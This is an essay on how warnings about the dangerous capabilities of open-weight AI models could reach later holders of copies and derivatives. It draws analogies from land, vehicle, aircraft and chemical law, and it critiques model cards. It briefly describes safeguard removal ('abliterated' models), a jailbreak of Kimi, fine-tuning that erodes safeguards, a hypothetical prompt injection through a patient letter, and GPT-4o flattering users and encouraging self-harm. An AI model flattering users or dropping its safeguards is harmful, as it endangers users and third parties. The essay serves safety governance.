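# Telling later holders of an AI model about its known dangerous capabilities

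## What notice means for a released AI model

A hazard notice for an AI model is any statement that informs someone who holds a copy of the model about a dangerous capability or a known failure of its safeguards. A capability is dangerous if it could materially contribute to severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Developers, governments and independent researchers test models for such capabilities. The developer can act on the results if the model runs only on its computers. But once the developer has published the model for anyone to download, other people copy it, alter it and pass it on, and those who end up running it may never learn what the tests found.

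### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, and they determine what the model does. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file private and lets customers use the model through an interface the developer controls. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

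"Open-weight" means less than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A later holder who lacks the training data cannot check what the model may have learned from it, and so must either test the model or rely on notice from somebody who has.

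Several parties can stand between the original developer, who trained and first released the model, and the person who finally uses it. People usually download the weights from a host, a platform such as Hugging Face that stores them. Anyone with a copy is a holder, and a holder who uses the model in a product, service or organisation is a deployer. A holder can also make a derivative, which is a new model produced by training the old one further on new data (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, or storing its weights less precisely to make the file smaller (compression). Derivatives can have their own derivatives, and the chain back to the original model is called the lineage. Each step in it is one generation. Developers normally publish the weights with a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, performance and limits and is the natural place for a hazard notice.

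Much of this copying and altering is ordinary. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips, so most people who hold the file cannot run it. A small organisation that wants such a model will look for a compressed copy, often made by a stranger. Some people also alter models to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and the results are called "abliterated". Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

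A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month at the time of the paper, because existing copies go on working and circulating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counts this permanence among the attractions of open weights, because no provider can change or retire a model that its users depend on. Tse and colleagues note that a corrected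 version helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to find the people using it and tell them about a problem, whereas the developer of a closed model can repair it without telling anyone.

### How a dangerous capability comes to light

The developer has the earliest chance to find dangerous capabilities, by testing the model before release. Tests can reveal abilities that nobody intended to create. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the Russian technology site The Geek described the model's stronger cybersecurity performance as an unexpected result of training. Its article, *Китайская Z.ai открыла веса мощной ИИ-модели GLM-5.3*, gave the model's score on a test called CyberGym as 84.5%, against 77.2% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. A holder can learn little from such a score about what someone could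 do with the model. A more informative result came at the end of October, when *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on a widely used browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The weights had been public for about two months by then, so anyone who downloaded them in August has a model card that predates the finding.

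Outside evaluators sometimes publish a warning before a model's weights are due to be published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The evaluators had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The assessment works as a hazard notice,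 though it isn't called one. But it is published on a US government website, so someone who downloads the weights from a host will see it only if the model card or the host links to it.

Other hazards become apparent only through misuse, which closed developers are better placed to detect. CBS News reported that Anthropic could see and ban accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Nobody can monitor a model running on private hardware in this way. According to *Public Safety*, part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, alterations to open models may be hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result. The evidence of a hazard may then be the harm it causes. Casper and colleagues cite findings that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

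Outside researchers can also report a finding to the developer and get no response. The security company Mindgard got an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to drop its safeguards and produce information on weapons and attacks. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back.

### Actual, constructive and inquiry notice

Whether a holder "had notice" of such a finding is a legal question. Under section 18 of California's Civil Code (Justia, *2010 California Code*, 2010), actual notice "consists in express information of a fact", while constructive notice is "imputed by law". For example, if a neighbour has a right of way across the garden of a house for sale, a buyer who is told about it has actual notice, and a buyer who isn't told but whom the law treats as knowing has constructive notice.

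- Actual notice: the seller tells the buyer about the right of way.
- Constructive notice: the right of way is in the county's land records, and the buyer never looks.
- Inquiry notice: the buyer sees a worn path running to the neighbour's gate and asks nobody about it.

In California, inquiry notice can give a person constructive notice. Under section 19 of the Civil Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), a person who knows of "circumstances sufficient to put a prudent person upon inquiry" has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry might have taught them. The Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have enacted for sales and other commercial dealings, has a similar rule. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Notice; Knowledge*), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from everything else they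 know.

A person can therefore have legal notice of a fact without knowing it. In California, a buyer of land takes it subject to earlier interests of which the buyer had actual or constructive notice, according to a court decision reproduced in Talkov Law's *Actual Notice vs. Constructive Notice vs. Inquiry Notice vs. Imputed Notice*. A model card on a public web page would have the force of a land record only if a legislature or a court gave it that force.

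### Warning, restriction and duty

A warning describes what the model can do. A restriction limits what the holder may do with the model. A duty is what the law requires of the holder, even if no one has warned them and they have agreed to nothing. People often treat these as the same thing, and can easily mistake a document that supplies one for a document that supplies another.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a warning and forbids nothing. The restrictions on the model are in Moonshot's licence, and they have almost nothing to do with that warning. TechInformed reports that the licence permits use, modification and distribution, but certain businesses that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement, and products above set user or revenue thresholds must carry Moonshot's branding. A company could comply with all of these terms without learning that the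 model can attack a network.

Even a restriction aimed at safety is a poor substitute for a warning. Many developers publish an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, sometimes as part of the licence. A holder can't tell from a ban on cyberattacks whether the model could carry one out, because a developer can put the same ban in the policy for a much weaker model.

A model holder's duties come from sources other than notice. A hospital, for example, has a legal duty to keep patient records secure whichever model it runs. But notice can affect what that duty requires in a given case, because a court deciding whether the hospital took enough care may consider what it knew, or should have found out, about the model.

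### The four steps, and where they break

Any scheme for telling later holders about a hazard has to complete four steps:

1. Recording: someone writes the hazard down.
2. Delivery: the record reaches the holder.
3. Matching: the holder can tell that the record concerns their own copy.
4. Action: the holder has a reason or an obligation to do something about it.

In a hypothetical case, developer A releases an open-weight model. A's tests showed that the model can carry out much of a network attack on its own, and A describes this in the model card. B, a software firm, fine-tunes the model on medical text and publishes the result with A's card attached. C, a hobbyist, compresses B's model so that it runs on a single machine, and uploads the smaller file under a new name with no card. Hospital D finds C's file, likes that the model is small and handles medical language well, and installs it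 on its own servers to summarise patient letters.

A completed the recording, but delivery failed at C's upload because D received only a file. Suppose somebody then posts A's warning on a public website and D reads it. Matching still fails, because D has no way to know that the warning concerns its own file, which has a different name and different numbers in it (a house, by contrast, stays at its address). It is also unclear how far A's warning still holds for C's file. Compression may have weakened the capability, and fine-tuning may have weakened the safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that training on common, harmless data can erode safeguards, so B may have made the model more dangerous without meaning to.

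D never reaches the point of acting. If it did, it would be wrong to dismiss A's documented capability, though it might well do so because a hospital that wants letters summarised has no interest in cyberattacks. D has placed the model inside its own network, and the tests of Kimi K3 began from that kind of access. If D also lets the model operate other software, an outsider who slipped instructions into a patient letter might be able to turn that capability against the hospital.

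D has no actual notice. It has constructive notice only if some rule of law treats A's card as known to everyone. D arguably has inquiry notice, because a medical model with no card and no stated origin might well make a prudent hospital ask where it came from. But the California rule treats a person as knowing only what the inquiry could have revealed. If C's page does not mention B, and C does not answer messages, D may learn nothing by asking.

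### How near open-weight models are to the frontier

D's position would matter little in practice if the models anyone can download were too weak to be dangerous. In 2026 the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. AISI's July comparison, which covered only cyber capability, tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level. It did about as well as the strongest models released four months before it. On simulated networks it got as far as a model nearly seven months older, though AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. These results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

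Newer measurements do not show the cyber gap closing further. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind closed models. The gap in general ability looks smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading open-weight models on 3 December with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores on a common index. The lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

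These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while AISI put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what a model can do. On 41 tasks that required working attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. AISI also cautions that its July figure does not predict when open-weight models will match the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

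AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Testers also gain some time, because they can learn from closed models which capabilities to look for in the next open release. Four closed models had already completed the simulated network attack when the evaluators tested Kimi K3 on it.

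## How hazard notices follow physical property, and why copied weights are different

A hospital that installs a model from a stranger is in much the same position as a person who buys land from one, except that legislatures and courts have built systems to tell new landowners about known problems with their land. Similar systems exist for cars, aircraft and industrial chemicals. These systems work in quite different ways, but each depends on facts about physical things that aren't true of model weights.

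### Land

US government agencies must warn people who buy land from them about hazardous substances there. The duty comes from section 120(h) of CERCLA, the 1980 law on cleaning up hazardous sites (U.S. Code, *Federal facilities*). It applies if a hazardous substance was stored on the land for a year or more, or if the agency knows one was released or disposed of there. The agency must state the type and quantity of the substance, and the dates, in both the contract of sale and the deed. But it only has to report what it finds in "a complete search of agency files", so the buyer may not learn about a spill that nobody recorded.

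The deed must also contain a promise that the United States has done the clean-up needed to protect health and the environment, and will do any further clean-up that proves necessary. Section 120(h) sets no penalty for leaving out the notice, so this promise is the buyer's main protection. The duties apply to all transfers of federally owned land to non-federal buyers, according to *CERCLA Section 120(h)*, a fact sheet from the General Services Administration, which manages government property. They don't require the buyer to warn the next one, who has to find the old deed in the county's land records.

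Another instrument, the environmental covenant, binds the later owners themselves. The *Uniform Environmental Covenants Act* (2003) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states. It has force only where a state enacts it, as the Maine Legislature did with its own *Uniform Environmental Covenants Act* (2005). The model Act covers sites where a clean-up leaves some contamination in the ground. The owner and the environmental agency sign a covenant that restricts use of the site, for example by banning houses or wells, and the covenant is recorded in every county where the land lies. It then "runs with the land", meaning it binds each later owner and tenant. Recording gives them constructive notice. If an owner breaks the covenant, the agency, the local government and certain others can ask a court to order compliance, though the Act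 itself creates no right to damages.

Covenants last forever unless their terms or a later legal step end them, and they survive even if the county forecloses on the land for unpaid tax. But a bank whose mortgage predates the covenant can end the covenant by foreclosing, unless the bank has agreed to give the covenant priority.

The drafters didn't think recording a covenant was enough. They wrote that legally sufficient knowledge "is no substitute for real information", because the people at risk include tenants, neighbours and children who wander onto the site, none of whom search county records. They suggested maps, signs and public databases. They also insisted that every covenant describe its parcel precisely enough for a title search to find it. Survey lines or coordinates are enough, and a description by landmarks may be too, such as one that starts at a black oak tree and follows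 a stone wall to a creek.

### Vehicles, aircraft and chemicals

A car's title certificate can carry a brand, a word such as "salvage" or "flood" that a state prints on it after serious damage. Usually an insurer pays the owner for a car that isn't worth repairing, takes the car and applies to the state for a salvage title. Anyone who later buys the car needs the title to register it, and so sees the brand. State law binds the insurer and the seller. Penalties vary by state, and a deceived buyer can usually sue the seller for fraud.

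Some sellers get rid of a brand by "title washing", which means registering the car in a state that doesn't recognise the brand and obtaining a clean title there. A federal database, the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System, makes this harder. Insurers and salvage yards must report to it every month and face a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. The database files each brand under the identification number stamped on the car, which stays the same when the title changes.

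Aircraft owners receive hazard warnings whether or not the aircraft is being sold. An airworthiness directive is an order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or other equipment. Under part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and thinks the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It publishes the directive in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and by statute, publication there counts as notice to everyone the directive affects. In an emergency, the FAA also contacts known owners and operators directly. The directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, and each flight without the required inspection or repair is a separate violation.

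Chemical warnings travel with shipments. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires the maker or importer of a hazardous chemical to write a safety data sheet for it, with 16 sections in a fixed order. The supplier sends the sheet with the first shipment to each customer, and again with the first shipment after a change. A supplier that learns something significant about a hazard has three months to add it to the sheet. Distributors must pass the sheet on, and employers must keep it where workers can reach it during their shifts. An employer who receives a labelled hazardous chemical without a sheet must obtain one. OSHA can fine a business that fails in any of these duties. The duties cover only workplaces, so someone who uses the same chemical at home has to rely on the label.

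### What the four systems rely on

Hazard notices for physical property reach later holders because a third party can see the transfer, knows who has the property, or can get hold of it if the notice fails.

| | Who has it | What makes a transfer visible | Who keeps a list of holders | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | One owner or a known group | A recorded deed | The county | Order the owner to comply on a site that can't move |
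| Vehicle | One owner or a known group | An application for a new title | The state | Refuse registration or impound the car |
| Aircraft | One owner or a known group | A change of registration | The FAA | Ground the aircraft |
| Chemical | Many firms, each with its own stock | A shipment from a supplier | Each supplier, for its own customers | Fine the supplier or employer, or seize the stock |
| Weights | Everyone who has copied the file and kept it | Nothing, unless a host logs the download | Nobody | Order known holders to delete their copies |

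Chemicals are the most similar to weights, because thousands of firms can have the same chemical at once. But a firm that runs out has to buy more, and its supplier has to include the safety data sheet if the sheet is new or has changed. Someone who holds weights can copy them for any number of other people without going back to the developer or the host. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer then cannot trace an instance of misuse to its source.

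Seizure and recall are no more effective. A court can order a company to delete a file, but it can't confirm that no other copies remain, and its orders have no force in other countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that digital copying makes any one country's restrictions unlikely to contain models already in circulation.

### Ten transfers and ten rounds of copying

Model weights, unlike cars, are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person can use them or pass them on without having any less of them. A car that changes hands ten times has one holder at the end. But if one person has a model, and in each of ten rounds every holder makes one copy for somebody new, the number of holders doubles each round and reaches 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

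Land law is written on the assumption that sellers have no further role after a sale. In its comments on the uniform act, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of an imaginary factory site that passes from its first owner, Peter Plating, to Rabbit Warehouses and then to a company called Ernie. The environmental agency doesn't need Rabbit's consent to amend the covenant, because Rabbit sold the site and kept no interest in it. If Rabbit had instead sold a copy of a model's weights, it would still have the whole model.

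Suppose that nine transfers in ten include the warning, and that a holder who never received it can't pass it on. The chance that the car's tenth buyer has the warning is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, about 35%. The average holder of the model is more likely to have it, because most copies are fewer than ten steps from the original. The expected number of holders with the warning grows by a factor of 1.9 in each round and reaches about 613, or 60% of the total. But about 411 holders don't have it, whereas the car has at most one current owner without it.

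The difference is even greater if someone discovers the hazard after the tenth transfer. The car has one owner, whose name is in the state's records, while the model has 1,024 holders and no one has a list of them. Even if an authority found and deleted 1,023 of the copies, the remaining holder could start the doubling again.

Real copying is less chaotic than this, because many people download from the same host. If a warning is on the model card before release, it can reach nearly everyone who downloads the model from its original page. But people who get the file from somebody else may never see that page, and people who downloaded it early, like the first users of GLM-5.3, have no reason to go back and check for warnings added later.

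### Restrictions that run with goods

A warning can accompany a thing without legal difficulty because it imposes no obligation on the person who receives it. A duty to pass the warning on is harder to impose, because it must attach to the thing itself to bind people who never dealt with the developer. Lawyers call a right or restriction of this kind a servitude. Environmental covenants, for example, are servitudes on land. Courts have been much less willing to allow servitudes on goods, and their reasons are relevant to model weights.

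Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, traces how courts have treated restrictions on later buyers. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848) an English court enforced a restriction on land against a later buyer who had known about it, and ten years afterwards another court applied the same reasoning to goods. Courts later abandoned this approach for goods. In 1904 a tobacco maker tried to enforce a minimum price printed on its invoices and boxes. The retailer had known of the condition, but the court held that "conditions of this kind do not run with goods". American courts reached similar results in cases about medicines, books and record players.

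The American legal scholar Zechariah Chafee took up the question in a 1928 article, *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (chattels are movable goods). He thought the English courts had given no adequate reason for treating goods differently from land, and he noted that the real problem in several American cases was that the restriction restrained trade. He also raised, without endorsing it, the argument that restrictions would slow the transfer of goods, which change hands quickly, whereas land stays in the same hands for years and changes owner only after a careful title search. He gave this argument more weight in 1956, when he wrote that courts should hesitate before putting new burdens on goods in the hands of later owners.

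Van Houweling observes that most of the buyers in these cases had the restriction in front of them on a label, so a lack of notice can't explain why the courts refused to enforce it. She distinguishes notice from salience, meaning whether buyers take in a term and let it affect their decision. In 1917 the US Supreme Court said of the plate on a record player that "not one purchaser in many would read such a notice". Not reading is often sensible for a cheap item, since simple sales would become slow and expensive if every buyer studied the terms.

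She finds the problem at least as bad in software. A developer can put far more terms in a file than would fit on a box, but the user clicks "I agree" with their attention on the program. According to the research she cites, most people don't read such agreements, and those who do often don't act on them. The user may also have nobody to ask, because a program that has passed through many versions may have thousands of unconnected contributors. Users of many open-weight derivatives are in much the same position.

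Her article drew replies even before publication: *Mobblog on Servitudes* (2008) records a week of debate about it on the University of Chicago's law faculty blog. Other scholars had already made the main arguments against her position, and she answers them:

- Richard Epstein argued, about land, that the law should enforce whatever terms owners choose as long as they record them. A bad restriction lowers the price of the property, so the person who creates it pays for it.
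- Glen Robinson argued that the law could require specific notice to every buyer of goods, and that this would solve the information problem.
- Robert Merges observed that digital content, unlike land, can carry notice of its own restrictions.

Epstein's argument depends on a public record, which goods don't have. Robinson's depends on each seller obeying the rule, and a hobbyist who uploads a compressed model under a new name may not know the rule exists. Putting a long warning beside the file is easy, as Merges says, but it doesn't make anyone read the warning.

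Merrill and Smith (2000), in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, give another reason why notice may not be enough. Suppose 100 people own watches, and one of them sells someone the right to use his watch on Mondays. The sale lowers the value of his own watch, but it also means that anyone buying one of the other 99 must check for Monday rights, and he doesn't compensate them for the trouble. Merrill and Smith conclude that the law limits property rights to a few standard forms to spare strangers this work. A public register makes checking easier, so it allows more kinds of rights, but people still have to read and understand the entries. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes later work by Mulligan that uses the same idea to defend the law's different treatment of land and goods.

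A model can attack a network whether or not anyone has written that down, so a hazard notice saves its reader the work of finding out. Monday rights are different, because nobody would need to check for them if the watch owner hadn't invented one. The watch example does support a standard format for notices. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and a deployer who has to work through a differently arranged card for each candidate will soon stop reading. Safety data sheets share a standard format, so a worker who has used one knows where to find the first-aid section in the next.

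The case law also suggests which holders a duty could reasonably reach. According to Van Houweling, early twentieth-century courts refused to bind ordinary buyers but did enforce restrictions on manufacturers who worked under a patent licence. A manufacturer can be expected to read the licence because it can't make the product without one. A firm that fine-tunes a model and republishes it looks more like the manufacturer, while a hospital that installs the result looks more like the ordinary buyer. American law has since become no friendlier to restrictions on buyers. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed a company to enforce a "single use only" label on a patented medical device, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). It held that a patent owner who sells an item can't use patent law to control what happens to it afterwards, even if the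 buyer knew of the restriction. Model developers generally license their weights rather than sell them, which raises separate questions of enforceability.

### Notice by type

Exact copies can avoid much of this difficulty. The 1,024 holders all have the same file, so testing one copy in effect tests them all, and a single published warning can cover every copy, whoever has it. Airworthiness directives work this way, with the FAA naming a type of aircraft and each operator having to check whether they have one. The method suits weights even better because exact copies stay identical, whereas two aircraft of the same design wear differently, so a directive may have to begin with an inspection of each one.

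If that is right, land deeds and car titles are the wrong comparison, and the number of copies matters much less than it seems to. Nobody has to attach a warning to each copy or track who holds it. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 already works as a notice by type, because anyone with the unaltered file can read the assessment as a description of their own copy, although what the model can do in practice also depends on the tools and software a deployer connects to it. Later findings are no harder to publish than early ones. For exact copies, notice by type largely solves the problem of recording hazards and makes it easy to match a notice to a copy.

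Hazard notices work much less well for derivatives of AI models. In aviation, a directive under part 39 still applies after someone has modified the component it concerns, and an owner who can no longer carry out the required repair must ask the FAA to approve another method. This is workable because the altered aircraft still has a serial number and maintenance records that connect it to its type. A fine-tuned model may have neither. Whether anyone can still match it to the original is a technical question, and no regulator has assigned it a type.

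Even a successful match wouldn't show whether the warning is still true. Under the rules on chemicals, a firm that makes a mixture must classify its hazards and write a new sheet. It may rely on the ingredients' sheets unless it knows, or should know, that they are wrong or incomplete. By analogy, a firm that fine-tunes a model would write a new card based on the old one. Chemists can often estimate a mixture's hazards from the proportions of its ingredients, but nobody can reliably calculate what a fine-tuned model will be able to do from the original model and the new training data, so somebody has to test it. Gomes notes that Hugging Face users increasingly make their own derivatives, and each one could need a test.

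Notices about models are also harder to deliver. The FAA has a register of aircraft owners, and most private aircraft need a yearly inspection at which a qualified mechanic checks for outstanding directives, so an owner who has never opened the Federal Register will usually find out within twelve months. Model deployers have no equivalent inspection, and no statute treats publication on an AI safety institute's website as notice to them. They also don't always share a pilot's motive for paying attention, which is that an unsafe aircraft endangers the person flying it. The victims of a dangerous model may be strangers, and some holders will want the capability that the notice describes.

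The missing list matters less for the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that these take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Far fewer organisations can run these models than people have downloaded the files, and many of them rent their computers from cloud companies that know who they are. Gomes is less reassuring about smaller models, because programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them. A list of operators is therefore most realistic for the largest models in their original form, which a notice by type also covers best. Both would probably miss a compressed derivative on a hospital's own server.

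## The case for a warning document that accompanies the weights

The simplest way to warn a hospital about a model someone else developed is to publish the warning in a document alongside the weights. Supporters of this approach assume that most deployers mean well and have the technical skill to act on what they read. Deployers also control things the developer doesn't, such as which files the model can open, which programs it can operate and who can send it text. Suppose the hospital doesn't know that its letter-summarising model can attack a network. If warned, it could run the model on a machine cut off from its other systems.

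OpenAI relied on this division of labour when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it told deployers that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models it runs itself. It also explained one risk and how to prevent it. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had chosen not to train that reasoning to follow its content rules, so it told developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users.

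A warning can also help deployers who fine-tune a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which standard tests often missed the damage that well-meaning users had done to a model's safeguards. A deployer who knows about such damage can check for it. A warning may help a holder who wants the dangerous capability choose a model, but no document could stop that person anyway.

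### From model cards to the Safety Card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) lists the card's sections, which cover the model and its intended use, its training data, test methods and results, and any ethical considerations or caveats. There is no section for dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to describe them under ethical considerations or caveats. Hugging Face later made the model card its standard document, but developers can leave out the part on bias, risks and limitations.

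Gao and colleagues read 265 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub to see what developers wrote about ethics. The documents outlined most risks only briefly, and their few suggestions for reducing those risks were too vague to act on. Many projects had copied their ethics passages word for word from one another. A deployer can't tell from a copied passage whether anyone tested the model it accompanies.

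The most recent large survey covers the 500 models that people had downloaded most from Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found:

| | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
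| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every popular model therefore has a place for a hazard notice. Three-quarters seem to have something about safety in it, but that figure is much too high as a count of hazard notices. One method Chae and colleagues describe for detecting safety content is to search the cards for keywords in twelve categories of risk. The keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards include "capabilit*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. The information security list includes "capabilities" and "availability", and the list for environmental impacts includes "environment*". A card that advertised "strong coding capabilities in any Python environment" would count in all three categories without containing a warning. Information security and CBRN were also the two most common categories in the survey, with 288 and 256 models.

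Gao and colleagues had the same problem with their keyword search. They checked a sample of 243 Hugging Face cards by hand and found that 36.2% of those the search had picked out had no relevant content. Most of the errors came from two words, "disclaimer" and "private", which they then dropped. That error rate can't be applied to the newer survey, which used different keywords, but it suggests that a keyword count can be far from a count of warnings.

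The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety keyword counts, so a deployer can't assume that a widely used model has a thorough card. The developer mattered far more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Broad keywords are less of a problem for this comparison than for the totals, though longer cards tend to score higher whatever they cover.

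Chae and colleagues also object to the content of the cards. A developer will often write that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or any observed failure. Developers also rarely disclose which other models shaped theirs, for example by generating its training data. As a remedy, Chae and colleagues propose a standard form called the Safety Card:

| Section | What the developer records |
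|---|---|
| 0. Scope | That the card gives information and doesn't guarantee safe use |
| 1. Identity and deployment | Name, version, size, training compute, the tools the model can use, intended and discouraged uses, and whether the developer expects others to modify it |
| 2. Heritage | The base model and its version, any further training or merging, and any other model that supplied training data or feedback |
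| 3. Alignment | How the developer trained the model to behave safely, whether people or another AI model judged its answers, and who tried to defeat its safeguards |
| 4. Observed behaviour | Responses to direct and disguised harmful requests, behaviour on medical, legal, financial, self-harm and child-safety topics, bias, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards |
| 5. Benchmarks (optional) | Scores on safety tests, with the method and date |
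| 6. Known limits | Specific failures, and what nobody has tested |
| 7. Derivatives | A notice to anyone who modifies or redistributes the model |
| 8. Related documents | The use policy and licence, the date of the last update, and a contact for safety concerns |

Several of these fields would improve on current practice. In section 4, a developer has to replace a general disclaimer with a result, such as the share of direct harmful requests the model refused. A deployer can see in section 6 which tests are still missing. With the date in section 8, people who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August could have seen that their card was older than Epoch AI's October finding.

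The form's main weakness is that it has no field for dangerous capabilities. One of its design principles is "Heritage over Capability", and most of section 4 is about what the model refuses to do. A refusal rate is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Moonshot could fill in every section for Kimi K3 and never mention that the model can attack a simulated company network. Adding a field for each capability tested, with the test conditions and the result, would fix this.

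### The notice to makers of derivatives

In section 7, the developer tells anyone who makes a derivative that the safety properties on the card apply only to "this specific release and checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the weights). Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card after new evaluations. Merging, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), adding synthetic data and retraining the model's safety behaviour all call for a new safety evaluation.

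The section also has recommendations for people who modify the model:

- Test again after any fine-tuning, at least with a spot-check of the main safety scenarios.
- Look for weakened safeguards even if the change seems minor.
- Keep the heritage section and add your own changes to it.
- Mark which parts of the old card still hold and which need new tests.

Suppose developer A had used this card for the model that ended up in hospital D. Software firm B, which fine-tuned the model on medical text, would have named A's model in its own card and run the tests again. As a redistributor, hobbyist C, who compressed B's model, would have had to do much the same, though compression isn't on the list of changes that call for a new evaluation. D would then have known where its file came from. But this depends on B and C cooperating. The card is only an "informational disclosure mechanism" (section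 0), so the "must" in section 7 has no legal force unless a licence or statute supplies it.

The notice also doesn't distinguish assurances from warnings, so if B reads that the old card no longer applies, it may discard both. It makes sense for A's assurances to lapse when B changes the model, because B may have damaged the safeguards. But a model that could attack a network before fine-tuning on medical text can probably still do so afterwards, and B should assume that it can until a test shows otherwise. A better notice would state that any modification ends the assurances, but that the warnings remain until somebody has retested the capability.

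### Do people use what developers disclose?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform the people they are meant to help. As Chae and colleagues summarise the argument, disclosure rules are expensive to follow, crowd out more useful information, can reduce competition, and widen the gap between more and less educated people.

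Chae and colleagues reply that these problems arise mainly with individual consumers, whereas model card readers are technically capable. They add that if developers don't document their models voluntarily, governments may impose something more burdensome. They accept that a card shouldn't overwhelm its readers and say they designed theirs with that in mind.

The point about technical skill applies well to a firm like B, which has to study the model closely to fine-tune it. If B reads the warning and adds a safeguard, all its customers benefit, whether or not they see the card. The argument is weaker for hobbyists and for a hospital that installs a finished model, and even experts may lack the time to read the card. The prospect of stricter regulation gives developers a reason to write cards but doesn't affect whether anyone uses them.

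The Safety Card has more than a hundred boxes and blanks, and its notice to makers of derivatives comes near the end. A short statement of the worst known hazard at the top, with the full form below, would serve a busy deployer better. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether better documentation reduces misuse, and they propose controlled experiments on how downstream developers behave.

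### Testing the weights after hostile modification

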